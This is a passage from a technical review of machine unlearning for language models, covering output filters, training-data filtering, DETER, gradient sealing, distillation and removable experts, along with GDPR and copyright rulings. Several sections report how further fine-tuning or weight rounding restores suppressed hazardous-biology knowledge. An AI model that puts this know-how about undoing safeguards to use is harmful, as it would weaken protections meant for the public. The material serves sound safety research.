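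OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that several other names still triggered the error after OpenAI fixed the mistake.

Neither statement mentions the model's weights, but the behaviour suggests an output filter, which doesn't change them. ZME Science reports that ChatGPT would talk freely about David de Rothschild, whose full name is David Mayer de Rothschild, and crashed only when it started to write "David Mayer". A model that had lost its knowledge of him wouldn't have been able to talk freely about him.

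A filter that matches names blocks both too much and too little. It can't distinguish people who share a name (there is also a historian called David Mayer), or a false accusation from a harmless mention. The same facts can still get through if the output refers to the person in another way.

### Why a filter is the baseline for non-disclosure

*Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker, Maurya and colleagues, 2024) evaluates simple instructions and filters on three tests of unlearning: the Harry Potter questions, TOFU and WMDP. It assumes that users reach the model only through the developer's service and don't try to trick it.

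Instructing Llama-2-7B to answer as if it had never known the Harry Potter books halved its familiarity score, but 20 steps of Eldan and Russinovich's fine-tuning lowered the score more. The instruction also cut the model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, from 57.7% to 18.9%, which is worse than guessing among the test's four options.

On TOFU, a similar instruction had no effect, but filtering the model's answers worked well. The table shows the results for forgetting 20 authors.

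| Filter | Forget-set questions blocked | Retain-set questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked whether the answer concerns a listed author | 92.2% | 99.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, asked the same | 92.5% | 21.2% |
| Llama-2-7B with a trained classifier | 97% | 93% |
| Search for the authors' names | 92% | 100% |

A plain search for names did about as well as GPT-4 because nearly every TOFU question names exactly one author. Real questions about a person often don't follow this pattern. Thaker and colleagues accept that their filters would fail TOFU's test of closeness to the retrained reference. With the name search, the truth ratio often can't be calculated, because the filter gives any answer containing a listed name a probability of zero and the formula divides by that probability.

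For WMDP, Thaker and colleagues filtered the questions instead of the answers, because the answers are single letters, which contain nothing for an output filter to check. They used Llama-2-7B to classify whether each question about biology or computing would suit a general college exam. If it would not, they instructed the main model to give a random wrong answer. The table shows accuracies, and its last three columns cover knowledge the model should keep.

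| Method | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | Hazardous chemistry | Virology | Computer security | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 44.0% | 45.8% | 52.4% | 65.0% | 58.1% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 45.8% | 25.9% | 45.0% | 57.1% |
| Instruction only | 48.7% | 39.8% | 39.0% | 41.6% | 66.0% | 46.1% |
| Question filter | 47.5% | 37.4% | 35.3% | 48.2% | 64.0% | 56.6% |

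Li and colleagues never applied RMU to chemistry, so the ten-point advantage over RMU that Thaker and colleagues report for the filter in that subject is actually an advantage over an untreated model. In biology and cybersecurity, RMU lowered accuracy at least twice as much as the filter did. The filter's advantage is that it did much less damage to the model's performance in virology and computer security.

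The filter seems to have missed most of the hazardous questions. It flagged only about 25% of the biology questions if the model answered every flagged one wrongly, as instructed, or about 42% if the model guessed instead. Both figures assume that flagged questions were no harder than the rest. A stronger filter model might well catch more.

These results are more mixed than the abstract's description of guardrails as "comparable to finetuning", but they are good enough to make a filter the baseline for any claim of non-disclosure. Non-disclosure concerns only what users can obtain, and a filter can often provide it without changing the weights. A developer who changes the weights for this purpose should show that the change hides more than the best available filter or blocks fewer harmless answers.

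The comparison should include adversarial prompts, which Thaker and colleagues left out, and long lists of forbidden subjects. The untrained Llama filter let through 75.3% of the correct answers about other authors when there were 2 authors to forget, but only 9.9% when there were 10.

### One model behind two kinds of access

In November 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model, which it described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

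Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model, so the difference between them cannot be that Anthropic deleted something from one. If an approved Mythos user gets an answer that a Fable user can't, the safeguards have prevented disclosure to the Fable user. Comparing Fable with a retrained reference would not measure how well those safeguards work. The relevant measurements are how often the safeguards stop hazardous requests, how often they stop harmless ones, and how reliably Anthropic checks who applies for Mythos. Li and colleagues' plan to give the public an RMU-treated model would depend on the same kind of checks, though it involves two different sets of weights.

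### Removing data and controlling outputs

Bogen and colleagues argue that researchers and policymakers often treat removing training data and suppressing outputs as interchangeable. If a developer removes every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data and retrains an image generator from scratch, the new model may still draw a figure close enough to infringe copyright, since the remaining data could include photographs of people in Spiderman costumes. Removing everything to do with comic books, spiders, and the colours red and blue might prevent this, but it would also remove much that the developer wanted to keep.

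CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, can draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse. Its training data included personal photographs from places such as Disney World. The model resembles a reference retrained without Disney's unlicensed pictures (the forget set), but it isn't a reference for removing the concept of Mickey Mouse.

A user can also bring back information that the developer removed. Bogen and colleagues imagine someone whose records a developer has deleted exactly. A user enters that person's address and other public details, and the model infers the person's health from patterns in data about similar people.

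Suppressing information can require someone to keep it. An output filter that blocks images of Spiderman has to recognize Spiderman, so the knowledge stays in the system even if the image model has lost it. Similarly, Facebook once asked users to upload intimate images that had been shared without consent to a separate tool so that it could find and remove copies.

Bogen and colleagues also warn against using a retrained model as evidence in a copyright case. A developer accused of copying a work might retrain without it, show that the new model produces something just as similar, and argue that the work can't have caused the output. But other copies or adaptations of the work may remain in the data, and two training runs on identical data can produce different outputs. Repeating the retraining several times would help with the second problem but not the first. The first is more serious,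 since Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that models completed passages even when the training data no longer contained exact copies of them.

### Erasing personal data

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to have organizations erase their personal data on certain grounds, such as withdrawn consent or unlawful processing. It has exceptions, including some for research and the public interest. Bogen and colleagues report that it is still very much in dispute whether the right covers trained models as well as datasets, although machine-learning researchers often assume that it does.

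If the law does cover models, the right technical objective depends on the complaint. If someone never agreed to have their data used in training, deletion is the natural objective. It may then be acceptable for the model to guess facts about them from other people's lawfully used data. The developer first has to define the forget set, which is hard. For a request to remove someone's photographs, Bogen and colleagues ask whether the set should include family pictures, or pictures where the person appears in the background.

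Non-disclosure is the remedy that fits an objection to what users are told. The EU's Court of Justice took this approach in 2019, when it required Google to hide certain links from searches for a person's name on the versions of its search engine for EU countries. Google didn't necessarily have to delete the underlying data. A filter could satisfy a duty like that, while exact deletion might not if the model could still guess the answer.

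The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, said in its Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that someone extracts personal data about people in the training data from it must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood that someone obtains such data through queries. Regulators have to consider all the means that people are reasonably likely to use.

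Unlike deletion, this standard concerns what people can get out of the model and involves no comparison with a retrained model. It is also stricter than ordinary non-disclosure. A filter can block queries, but it can't stop someone who holds the weights from extracting the data, so recovery tests are directly relevant. Under the opinion, regulators can order the developer of an unlawfully trained model to erase the unlawful part of the dataset or, where that isn't possible and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model itself. The opinion leaves regulators to assess particular models case by case.

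### Correcting a false statement

Article 16 of the GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. In March 2025, the Austrian privacy organization noyb filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. When Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his children and received a 21-year prison sentence. The answer also contained correct details, such as his home town and the number and sex of his children. noyb asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the defamatory output and adjust its model to stop producing such errors.

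Deletion doesn't suit this complaint. Probably no training document described the murders, in which case there is nothing to put in a forget set. Deleting the pages that do mention Holmen could even lead the model to make up more, because it would have less information about him. Bogen and colleagues suggest that correction could mean retraining on corrected data, but that helps only if the error was in the data.

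Model editing comes closer because it is meant to make the model give a particular true statement, but the model's answers to related questions would also have to be consistent with that statement, and edits often fail there. For a private person, training the model to say that it has no reliable information would also get rid of the falsehood. A filter on Holmen's name would work too, but it would also block every true statement about him.

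By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story. noyb argued that the false information might still be inside the model. This is possible because a search result changes what the model reads before answering, but not its weights. Whether adding search satisfies the duty of correction depends on whether that duty applies only to the answers or to the weights as well.

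A duty of accuracy also counts against obfuscation with false facts. If a developer responded to an erasure request with a method like WHP+, which attaches a made-up life story to the person's name, that person would have a new reason to complain, because the information would be inaccurate.

### Memorized song lyrics

The question of what a model's weights store arises most sharply in copyright law. On 11 November 2025, the Regional Court of Munich I decided a case that GEMA, the German collecting society for music, had brought against OpenAI over the lyrics of well-known German songs. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained its models on the lyrics. OpenAI argued that the models store only statistical patterns, that users are responsible for what their prompts produce, and that an EU exception for text and data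 mining covers the training.

The court found that simple requests, such as asking for the lyrics of a named song, made ChatGPT reproduce much of the text almost word for word. It concluded that the lyrics were fixed in the model's weights, that this alone was a reproduction under copyright law, and that the outputs were further infringements. GEMA didn't have to show where in the model the lyrics were, only that the model could generate text in which they were recognizable.

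The court granted an injunction, damages and a right to information, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). It dismissed a claim that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* notes that the court recognized how hard it is to remove training data from a model but still required the provider to prevent further infringement. Bird & Bird suggests filters, licences or retraining for future versions.

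By the court's reasoning, a filter would be only a partial fix, because it would stop the outputs but leave the copy in the weights. Deletion may not be necessary, though. The court inferred the copy from what the model could reproduce, so a model trained on the lyrics but no longer able to reproduce them might not contain a copy in this sense. Likelihood suppression would then be the closest technical match to the court's reasoning.

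The difficult case is a model that reproduces text only after someone changes it. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues rounded the weights of their NPO model, it again reproduced much of Harry Potter. The Munich ruling gives little guidance on whether such text counts as a copy, because the lyrics in that case came out in response to simple questions.

The ruling isn't final. OpenAI appealed, arguing that the court misunderstood how models work, according to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026). Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court.

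The same Munich judges went further on 31 July 2026, in a case about six songs and the music generator Suno. According to DATEV's *Urteil GEMA gegen SUNO*, GEMA had given Suno the original lyrics, the title and a style, but no melody, harmony or rhythm. Similar melodies in the output are therefore better evidence of memorization than repeated lyrics. Conventus Law reports that the court prohibited the copying during training in the United States, the copy memorized in the model, offering the model to the public, and the outputs. This judgment wasn't final either when Rhein-Zeitung's *KI und Urheberrechte* reported it.

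Only days before the OpenAI ruling, an English court had reached the opposite conclusion about weights, holding in a case brought by Getty Images that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* treats the contrast as a sign of how unsettled the law is. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a commentary on the Munich decision, prefers the English view and objects that statistical relationships aren't copies. This objection is persuasive for most of what a model learns, but less so for lyrics that come out nearly word for word whenever a user asks for them.

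### When the text was never in the weights

According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Munich court had pointed to a pending EU case, *Like Company v Google*, to clarify some of these questions. The case may not do so. A Hungarian publisher complains that Google used its articles to train Gemini and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the Court of Justice to refuse to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on these articles. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) addresses training anyway but warns that some of these views are provisional. One is that the exception for text and data mining generally permits training unless the rights holder has opted out.

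The recommendation mainly concerns articles that Gemini fetches from the web while answering a question. According to Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles*, this may infringe a publisher's rights if the chatbot bypassed a paywall or similar barrier, or if its answer reuses the article's wording so recognizably that the user no longer needs the original. Reporting the facts alone is allowed. The provider is responsible if the infringing use is part of its business model, or if the provider has not taken credible and effective measures to prevent it.

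*Setback for Google* (Landauro and Foo, 2026) reports that the opinion doesn't bind the court, which will rule in the coming months. If the court follows the opinion, no form of unlearning could satisfy this duty, because the article reaches the model through the prompt and a model retrained without it could repeat it just as well. The provider would have to control what the chatbot fetches and shows.

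## Leaving a subject out of training

The most direct way to keep a subject out of a model is to leave it out of the training data. This requires a whole training run, and none of the experiments with RMU on hazardous biology included a model trained this way. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on the same data without texts about hazardous biology. The filtered models are the closest thing to a concept-free reference for the biology questions in WMDP.

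### How the filter works

The training data contained about 500 million documents, too many for people to read. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model go through 15,231 papers on hazardous biology and list technical terms that rarely appear in general text. They kept a term only if hazardous papers made up at least 40% of its occurrences in a collection of biology papers, which left 6,178 terms. A program then flagged every document that contained two or more of them.

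The strong filter discards every flagged document, about 8% of the documents for the main stage of training and 9% of those for a shorter final stage. The weak filter also discards every flagged document in the main stage, but in the final stage a small classifier checks the flagged documents and clears about half of them. Even when the classifier checked flagged documents in both stages, building and running the filter took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

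In a test, the list of terms caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but roughly half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The 98% may be too high, because the test drew its web pages from those the list had already flagged and so couldn't count hazardous pages the list had missed. The filtered models are therefore imperfect references, since their training data probably included a little hazardous biology and lacked a lot of harmless science.

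### What a model scores without the subject

Many WMDP questions are easy to guess. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, and three other language models all answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly from the options alone, so O'Brien and colleagues also scored their models without those 405. In another version of the test, a program presents each answer to the model separately, measures the probability the model assigns to it, and picks the most probable one. Random guessing gives 25% in every column of the table.

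| Model | All hazardous biology questions | Without guessable questions | Options not shown | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Models trained on almost none of the subject still scored about 40% on the full test. After RMU, Zephyr-7B scored 31.2% and Llama-3-8B scored 25.0%, although before RMU both were stronger than the unfiltered model here. Filtered versions of them would probably also have scored at least 40%, so RMU seems to have lowered their scores well below what removing the concept requires. The filtered models drop to about chance when the options are hidden, which suggests that most of their advantage over guessing comes from clues in the options.

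The filtered models might also have scored lower only because the filter removed examples of multiple-choice questions. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on about 99,000 more documents of multiple-choice questions. Both gained about two points, so the gap between them remained.

General ability barely changed, but filtering might still damage a stronger model's abilities. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the hazardous questions, and a model that scores 45% on MMLU has few advanced skills to lose.

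### How much later training the filtered models withstood

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal states on hazardous text, much as RMU does. They first trained the models further on Wikipedia articles unrelated to hazardous biology. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change. Circuit breaking had evidently left the knowledge in the weights, as RMU does.

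They then trained the models on the hazardous papers for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training throughout, more than ten times as long as the models with post-hoc safeguards. Because this training teaches the subject, the filtered models also serve as a control, which most recovery tests on hazardous knowledge lack.

Casper overstated the filtered model's resistance when he said, in the University of Oxford's (2025) announcement of the study, that it "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities". The paper itself concedes that anyone able to run 100 steps of training could cheaply run thousands more. It suggests that good training data would be harder to get, since making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a later review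 that Casper led, accepts that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, which would mean that a developer can only make harmful training more laborious.

### What filtering leaves open

A model can use information in its prompt whether or not it learned that information in training. O'Brien and colleagues generated 1,000 questions from abstracts of hazardous-biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well, but adding circuit breaking made them fail even with the abstract available. Every combination of defences failed when the testers both trained the model further and supplied the abstract.

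This weakness could be useful to a company that runs its own model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting a filtered model to a database of sensitive research only for users the company trusts. The public and specialists could then use the same weights.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried the approach behind *Who's Harry Potter?*, adding false information. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with wrong facts and mixed these versions into the final stage of training. This gave no clear improvement over filtering alone and often raised scores on the hazardous questions. They suspect the false papers still made the models more familiar with the language of biology, which helps with guessing.

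Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that filtering works for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for narrow scientific topics or general tendencies such as toxic language. A plausible reason is that a model needs specific documents to learn virology but can pick up toxic language from almost any kind of text.

### Training against a subject

Filtering doesn't train a model to avoid the missing subject, and the model may still learn some of it from the remaining data. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) use the discarded documents to push the model away from the subject while it learns everything else. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in and trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion weights.

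Glarou and Jaggi used a classifier to rank web documents by medical content and removed the top 20% of the text. They trained the model normally on the rest, but after every 50 steps they added one step of gradient ascent on the most medical quarter of the removed text. Gradient ascent tends to severely damage a finished model, but it did limited damage here, possibly because the ordinary training between these steps maintained the model's other abilities. Of the seven suppression losses they compared on the smallest model, gradient ascent best balanced resistance and general performance.

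To measure resistance, they trained each model on medical papers until it predicted unseen medical papers as well as a model of the same size trained without filtering. The table gives the results for the largest models. The three loss columns show how much each model's loss differed from the unfiltered model's before this medical training. A higher loss means worse predictions. Token filtering hides individual medical words instead of removing whole documents.

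| Method | Loss, medical questions | Loss, biology questions | Loss, general text | Medical tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering alone | +1.27 | +.44 | −.02 | .10 million |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | +.06 | .23 million |
| Filtering, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | +.06 | .15 million |
| DETER | +4.09 | +.59 | +.01 | 2.09 million |

With DETER, the model needed about 20 times as many tokens to catch up as it did with filtering alone. The factor was about 3 for the smallest models and grew with model size. Glarou and Jaggi tested only medicine and trained each model once. RMU made the model worst at medical questions, but that model caught up after 150,000 tokens. A model's performance on a subject is therefore a poor guide to how slowly it will learn that subject.

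The 2.09 million tokens are only about 0.01% of what the model had trained on. They equal roughly 340 papers of the average length in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, compared with 16 for filtering alone.

Filtering looks far weaker here than in *Deep Ignorance*, where it resisted 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, most likely because the studies measured different things. Answering questions on hazardous biology requires particular facts, but a model can get better at predicting medical papers just by learning their vocabulary and style. The unfiltered models in this study were also small, so the filtered models had less to learn to match them. Multiplying the 300 million tokens by 20 would therefore be the wrong way to estimate DETER's resistance on hazardous biology.

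### Resistance as a goal of its own

DETER overshoots the standard of concept removal, which is to behave like a model never trained on the subject. The filtered model, which serves as that reference, catches up after 0.10 million tokens, while DETER's model needs 20 times as many. DETER isn't deletion either, because every step of gradient ascent uses medical documents, so they still influence the weights, but in the opposite direction from usual. An author who objected to the use of a paper in training would have just as much reason to object to this use.

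The difference is clearest in a model that never learned the subject. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, fine-tuned a small model on TOFU, leaving out 20 of the dataset's invented authors. They then applied unlearning methods to the model, using a few facts about those authors, and afterwards trained it on other facts about them. This later training raised the score from .112 to .326 after NPO and from .032 to .257 after RMU, on a measure of how much of an answer the model can reproduce.

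This model is already the retrained reference for the 20 authors. A perfect deletion method would leave it unchanged, and so give it no protection against learning about them later. Li and colleagues call that protection preemptive unlearning. Their definition, which uses no reference model, specifies a class of later training procedures. None of these procedures may raise the model's ability in the forbidden subject above one threshold while keeping its general usefulness above another. A claim of resistance therefore applies only to the procedures in that class.

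The method first trains a throwaway copy of the model on examples of the subject to find the units that respond most. It then pushes those units' inputs in the real model far below zero, where common activation functions are almost flat. Training computes its adjustments by multiplying slopes along each path through the network, so a slope near zero blocks most of the adjustment along that path. In a preliminary experiment, completely blocking the most responsive 10% of units in each layer reduced later learning by only 24%, evidently because most of the learning took other paths.

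### Passing a model's behaviour to a fresh one

If a model has already learned the subject, one alternative to full retraining is distillation, in which a "student" model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a "teacher". In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first ran an idealized test, training an ordinary model to imitate one that had never been trained on the unwanted material. A few steps of further training still brought the unwanted ability back. Training a model to imitate the right teacher can therefore leave the old knowledge in its weights.

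The result changes if the student starts from random weights. Lee and colleagues suppressed the unwanted ability in a teacher, then trained a new student on the teacher's outputs. The student learned the wanted abilities but not the unwanted one. This makes sense because knowledge that no longer affects the teacher's outputs can't reach a student that learns only from them.

The method could fail if the teacher still gives paraphrases of a suppressed answer, as models did after NPO on TOFU, because the student will learn them too. The suppression has to be thorough on everything the student trains on.

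This method requires a second round of training. Lee and colleagues reduce the training needed by starting from a copy of the suppressed model with noise added to its weights, instead of from random weights. More noise presumably destroys more of the hidden knowledge but leaves the student more to relearn. Many developers already distil large models into smaller ones, so they would mainly need to add the suppression step beforehand. Lee and colleagues' approach also made suppression more durable on WMDP. However, O'Brien and colleagues point out that these experiments used models with at most 500 million weights and at most 500 steps of adversarial training, a twentieth of the steps in their own test.

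### Confining a subject to removable parts

Knowledge localization concentrates what a network learns about a subject in one part of the network so that the developer can remove that part. Earlier versions, such as gradient routing, do this during pretraining by letting text on the subject change only a reserved set of weights. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to mixture-of-experts models that have already been trained. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token.

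Their method, REX, adds eight experts to every layer, copied from the experts that hazardous text uses most relative to general text. In the training that follows, hazardous text updates only the new experts, while general text updates only the original ones and can't be routed to the new ones. Two additional loss terms train the router to send hazardous text to the new experts. The developer then removes the new experts and applies a light version of RMU to the remaining model.

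The table shows three models' accuracy on WMDP's biology questions through these steps and 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues had removed the life-science material from the fine-tuning data.

| Stage | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts removed | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| New experts removed, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
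| The same, then fine-tuned | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Fine-tuned with the new experts attached, then removed | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| RMU alone, then fine-tuned | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |

Jin and colleagues emphasize the fifth row, where the developer puts the new experts back for fine-tuning and removes them again before release. That figure describes the model on the day of release. The fourth row is the better guide to what happens afterward, because someone who downloads the model doesn't have the removed experts. Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 return almost exactly to their accuracy before RMU. Fine-tuning undid the suppression in both models, but not the removal of the experts.

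The fourth row is about 16 points below the last one for all three models, so REX removes something that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't bring back. But much of the hazardous knowledge remains in the original experts and other shared parts of the network. The method also somewhat reduces general ability. Jin and colleagues report that removing the experts lowers Qwen3.5's MMLU score by less than three points, but this compares the model with and without those experts after the other changes. The loss is 5.2 points compared with the original model, mostly in biology and health subjects.

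In return, the developer gets two models from one training run. With the new experts attached, Qwen3.5 scores 80.8% on the hazardous questions even after RMU, so approved researchers could keep a model close to the original.

### A deletion request after training

A developer who relies on filtering has to retrain the model when a deletion request arrives after training, unless the filter had already removed the documents in question. One training run in *Deep Ignorance* took about 15,600 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 GPUs, for a model far smaller and weaker than current commercial ones.

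Even when a developer trains a new model, a subject filter removes different documents from those named in a deletion request. Suppose a virologist asks a developer to delete three papers. The strong filter would probably remove them, along with more than 40 million other documents, and the resulting model would differ greatly from the retrained reference, which lacks only the three papers. If a novelist asked for their novels to be deleted, the filter would probably leave them in the data.

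Removable experts have the same limitation, since they hold a subject the developer chose in advance, not the contribution of particular documents. Distillation can start after a request arrives, but the student learns whatever the suppressed teacher's outputs still reveal, and the procedure does not guarantee that the student will match a model retrained without the data. Sharded training, or a copy of the model saved before the documents entered training, works better when nobody could have predicted which documents would need to be removed.

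## Which word, reference and baseline belong to which claim

Saying that a model has "unlearned" something can mean that the developer deleted documents, removed a whole subject or trained the model not to discuss it. Deeb and Roger noted in 2024 that researchers used the word both for removing information and for making it harder to access. Several groups have since tried to define it, but their proposed definitions conflict.

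### Who gets the word

In *The Term “Machine Unlearning” Is Overused in LLMs*, the slides for their conference talk, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) would reserve "machine unlearning" for deletion, with a retrained model as the standard. Refusal, suppression, editing, obfuscation and filtering would keep their own names. They describe a recurring mismatch in which researchers claim to match a retrained model, build a method that controls outputs, and measure only whether the expected outputs have disappeared.

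Triantafillou and colleagues propose much the same distinction but use "unlearning" for concept removal instead, and call deletion "untraining". They argue by analogy with training and learning. Training fits a model to a finite set of examples, while learning means that the model also does well on new examples of the same kind. Untraining should therefore undo the fit to the listed examples, and unlearning should remove the model's ability on all examples of that kind, including unlisted ones.

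The analogy is neat, but it would rename most of the older literature, which defined unlearning by comparison with retraining. It also conflicts with the other proposal. Triantafillou and colleagues count removing hazardous biology knowledge from a model as unlearning, but not deleting one user's records, while Yoon and colleagues do the opposite. As long as both usages are common, a paper has to name its reference model whichever word it uses.

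*SoK* keeps the broad word and sorts methods by what their designers intend. Gradient ascent and NPO count as removal, while refusal training, training on wrong answers, scrambling internal states and filtering outputs count as suppression. This scheme is weak because, as *SoK* acknowledges, a designer's intention doesn't determine the result. *SoK* describes an experiment that compared a model's internal states for three groups of similar invented data: some to forget, some to keep and some the model had never seen. After unlearning, the states for the data to forget lay far from those for both other groups. If the model had lost this data, the states should have resembled those for the data it had never seen. *SoK* concludes that gradient ascent teaches a model to recognize the data to forget and respond as if it didn't know it, which is suppression.

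The word "deletion" can also be confusing. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses "data deletion" to mean removing a record from storage, which does not by itself change a trained model.

### Objections to a strict definition

A model that doesn't answer may be enough for the many developers who only need to keep certain content from users. *SoK* holds that suppression can be sufficient, and even preferable to removal, if the model no longer reproduces the material under the expected conditions of use. Yoon and colleagues largely agree, and differ here more about labels than about engineering. They object when researchers present suppression as deletion, because the data's influence may survive as a derived capability or resurface after further training.

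*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* considers suppression enough to stop verbatim copying of protected text but requires true forgetting for hazardous knowledge. None of the three families of methods it reviews achieves true forgetting. The survey's definition of true forgetting also amounts to deletion, which doesn't quite fit this requirement because hazardous knowledge calls for concept removal.

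Another objection is that nobody can afford to retrain a frontier model just to obtain a reference. Yoon and colleagues reply that a goal doesn't change because it is hard to reach. Besides an earlier copy of the model, they accept substitutes such as a reference that repeats only the fine-tuning stage or a comparison on a smaller model. A developer who has none of these can make a weaker claim. This settles the vocabulary, but it means that hardly any paper could claim unlearning for data scattered through the original training of a large model.

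A retrained model may also be the wrong target, because it may make up an answer or still give the right one, and the person who asked for deletion may want neither. Yoon and colleagues answer that deletion doesn't guarantee accuracy or silence. They say that a developer who wants the model to stay silent about something in its authorized data is setting a policy and should test it as one. Their reply is sound, but it means that meeting the strictest technical goal can still leave the person who made the request dissatisfied.

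Yoon and colleagues see an advantage in deletion because it starts from something objective, a fixed list of examples. By contrast, a request to forget that Paris is the capital of France leaves open whether the model may still say that the Eiffel Tower stands in the capital of France. However, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, point out that in practice developers are not given such a list either. A songwriter can ask a company to stop its model from reproducing a song without knowing which documents, quotations and near-duplicates, among trillions of words, enable it to do so. Their benchmark, CLEANSLATE, tests methods for turning such requests into forget sets for songs and books. Forget sets chosen by shared words or exact strings often led to weak suppression. Deletion therefore has an objective target only after someone has used judgement to choose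 the forget set. *SoK* looked for real cases to show what users should submit and found no commercial product that explicitly offers unlearning.

Finally, researchers could keep "unlearning" as an umbrella term and add qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning". Yoon and colleagues accept this as a reasonable compromise if each qualifier also specifies what counts as evidence. Triantafillou and colleagues are more sceptical, because "data unlearning" could describe either the data a developer gives a method or the result the method achieves. Giving a method three documents to unlearn might change nothing, remove only the influence of those documents or remove the model's knowledge of a whole subject.

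They give NPO as an example of the confusion. After NPO, a model often paraphrases the answer it was supposed to lose, and they ask whether this is a failure, given that nobody specified whether NPO should delete the listed sentences or the knowledge behind them. That is a fair question in general, but it can be answered for the TOFU benchmark of invented authors. TOFU's forget set contains everything the model was taught about those authors, so the retrained reference and the concept-free reference are the same model. NPO's answers stayed much closer to the original answers than that reference model's did, so NPO failed to delete either the sentences or the knowledge.

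### Three meanings of "obfuscation"

Sun and colleagues define obfuscation as adding incorrect or irrelevant knowledge that competes with the true fact. They include *Who's Harry Potter?* and count NPO as an early form, arguing that it makes false statements more probable than true ones. Including NPO is questionable because its loss contains no false statements and only lowers the probability of the listed answers.

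Yoon and colleagues use "obfuscation" for making a model unreliable or uninformative, either by distorting its internal states or by training it towards uniform uncertainty. They classify *Who's Harry Potter?* as editing, because it trains the model on replacement text, and NPO as likelihood suppression. Hu and colleagues use the word most broadly, for any method that hides outputs while the knowledge remains recoverable, so they also apply it to gradient ascent.

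NPO is therefore a removal method in *SoK*, suppression for Yoon and colleagues and obfuscation for Sun and colleagues. The disagreement even reaches DF-MCQ, Sun and colleagues' own method of flattening multiple-choice answers, which they present as true unlearning. Yoon and colleagues' example of an obfuscation loss is

L = average over forget examples and tokens of KL(P ‖ U)

where P is the model's distribution over the next token and U gives every token the same probability. DF-MCQ applies the same idea to answer options instead of tokens. By this classification, the proposed cure for obfuscation is itself obfuscation.

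### What MUSE and RWKU measure

Lee and colleagues' MUSE benchmark, which uses news articles and Harry Potter novels, has six criteria. Three reflect the data owner's interests: the model shouldn't recite the text, answer questions about it or reveal that it trained on it. The other three reflect the developer's interests: the model should stay useful in general, when the forget set is large, and when unlearning requests arrive one after another.

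The third criterion uses membership inference. The score is

PrivLeak = (AUC of treated model − AUC of retrained reference) ÷ AUC of retrained reference

Here AUC is the chance that a random passage from the forget set scores as less familiar to the model than a random passage it was not trained on. The original model's AUC is close to 0 because the forget set scores as much more familiar. The reference model's AUC is .47, close to the .5 expected when the two kinds of passage score alike. The table shows results for the news articles. PrivLeak is in percent, and the other scores are based on word overlap.

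| Model | Recites forget set | Answers questions about forget set | PrivLeak | Answers questions about retain set |
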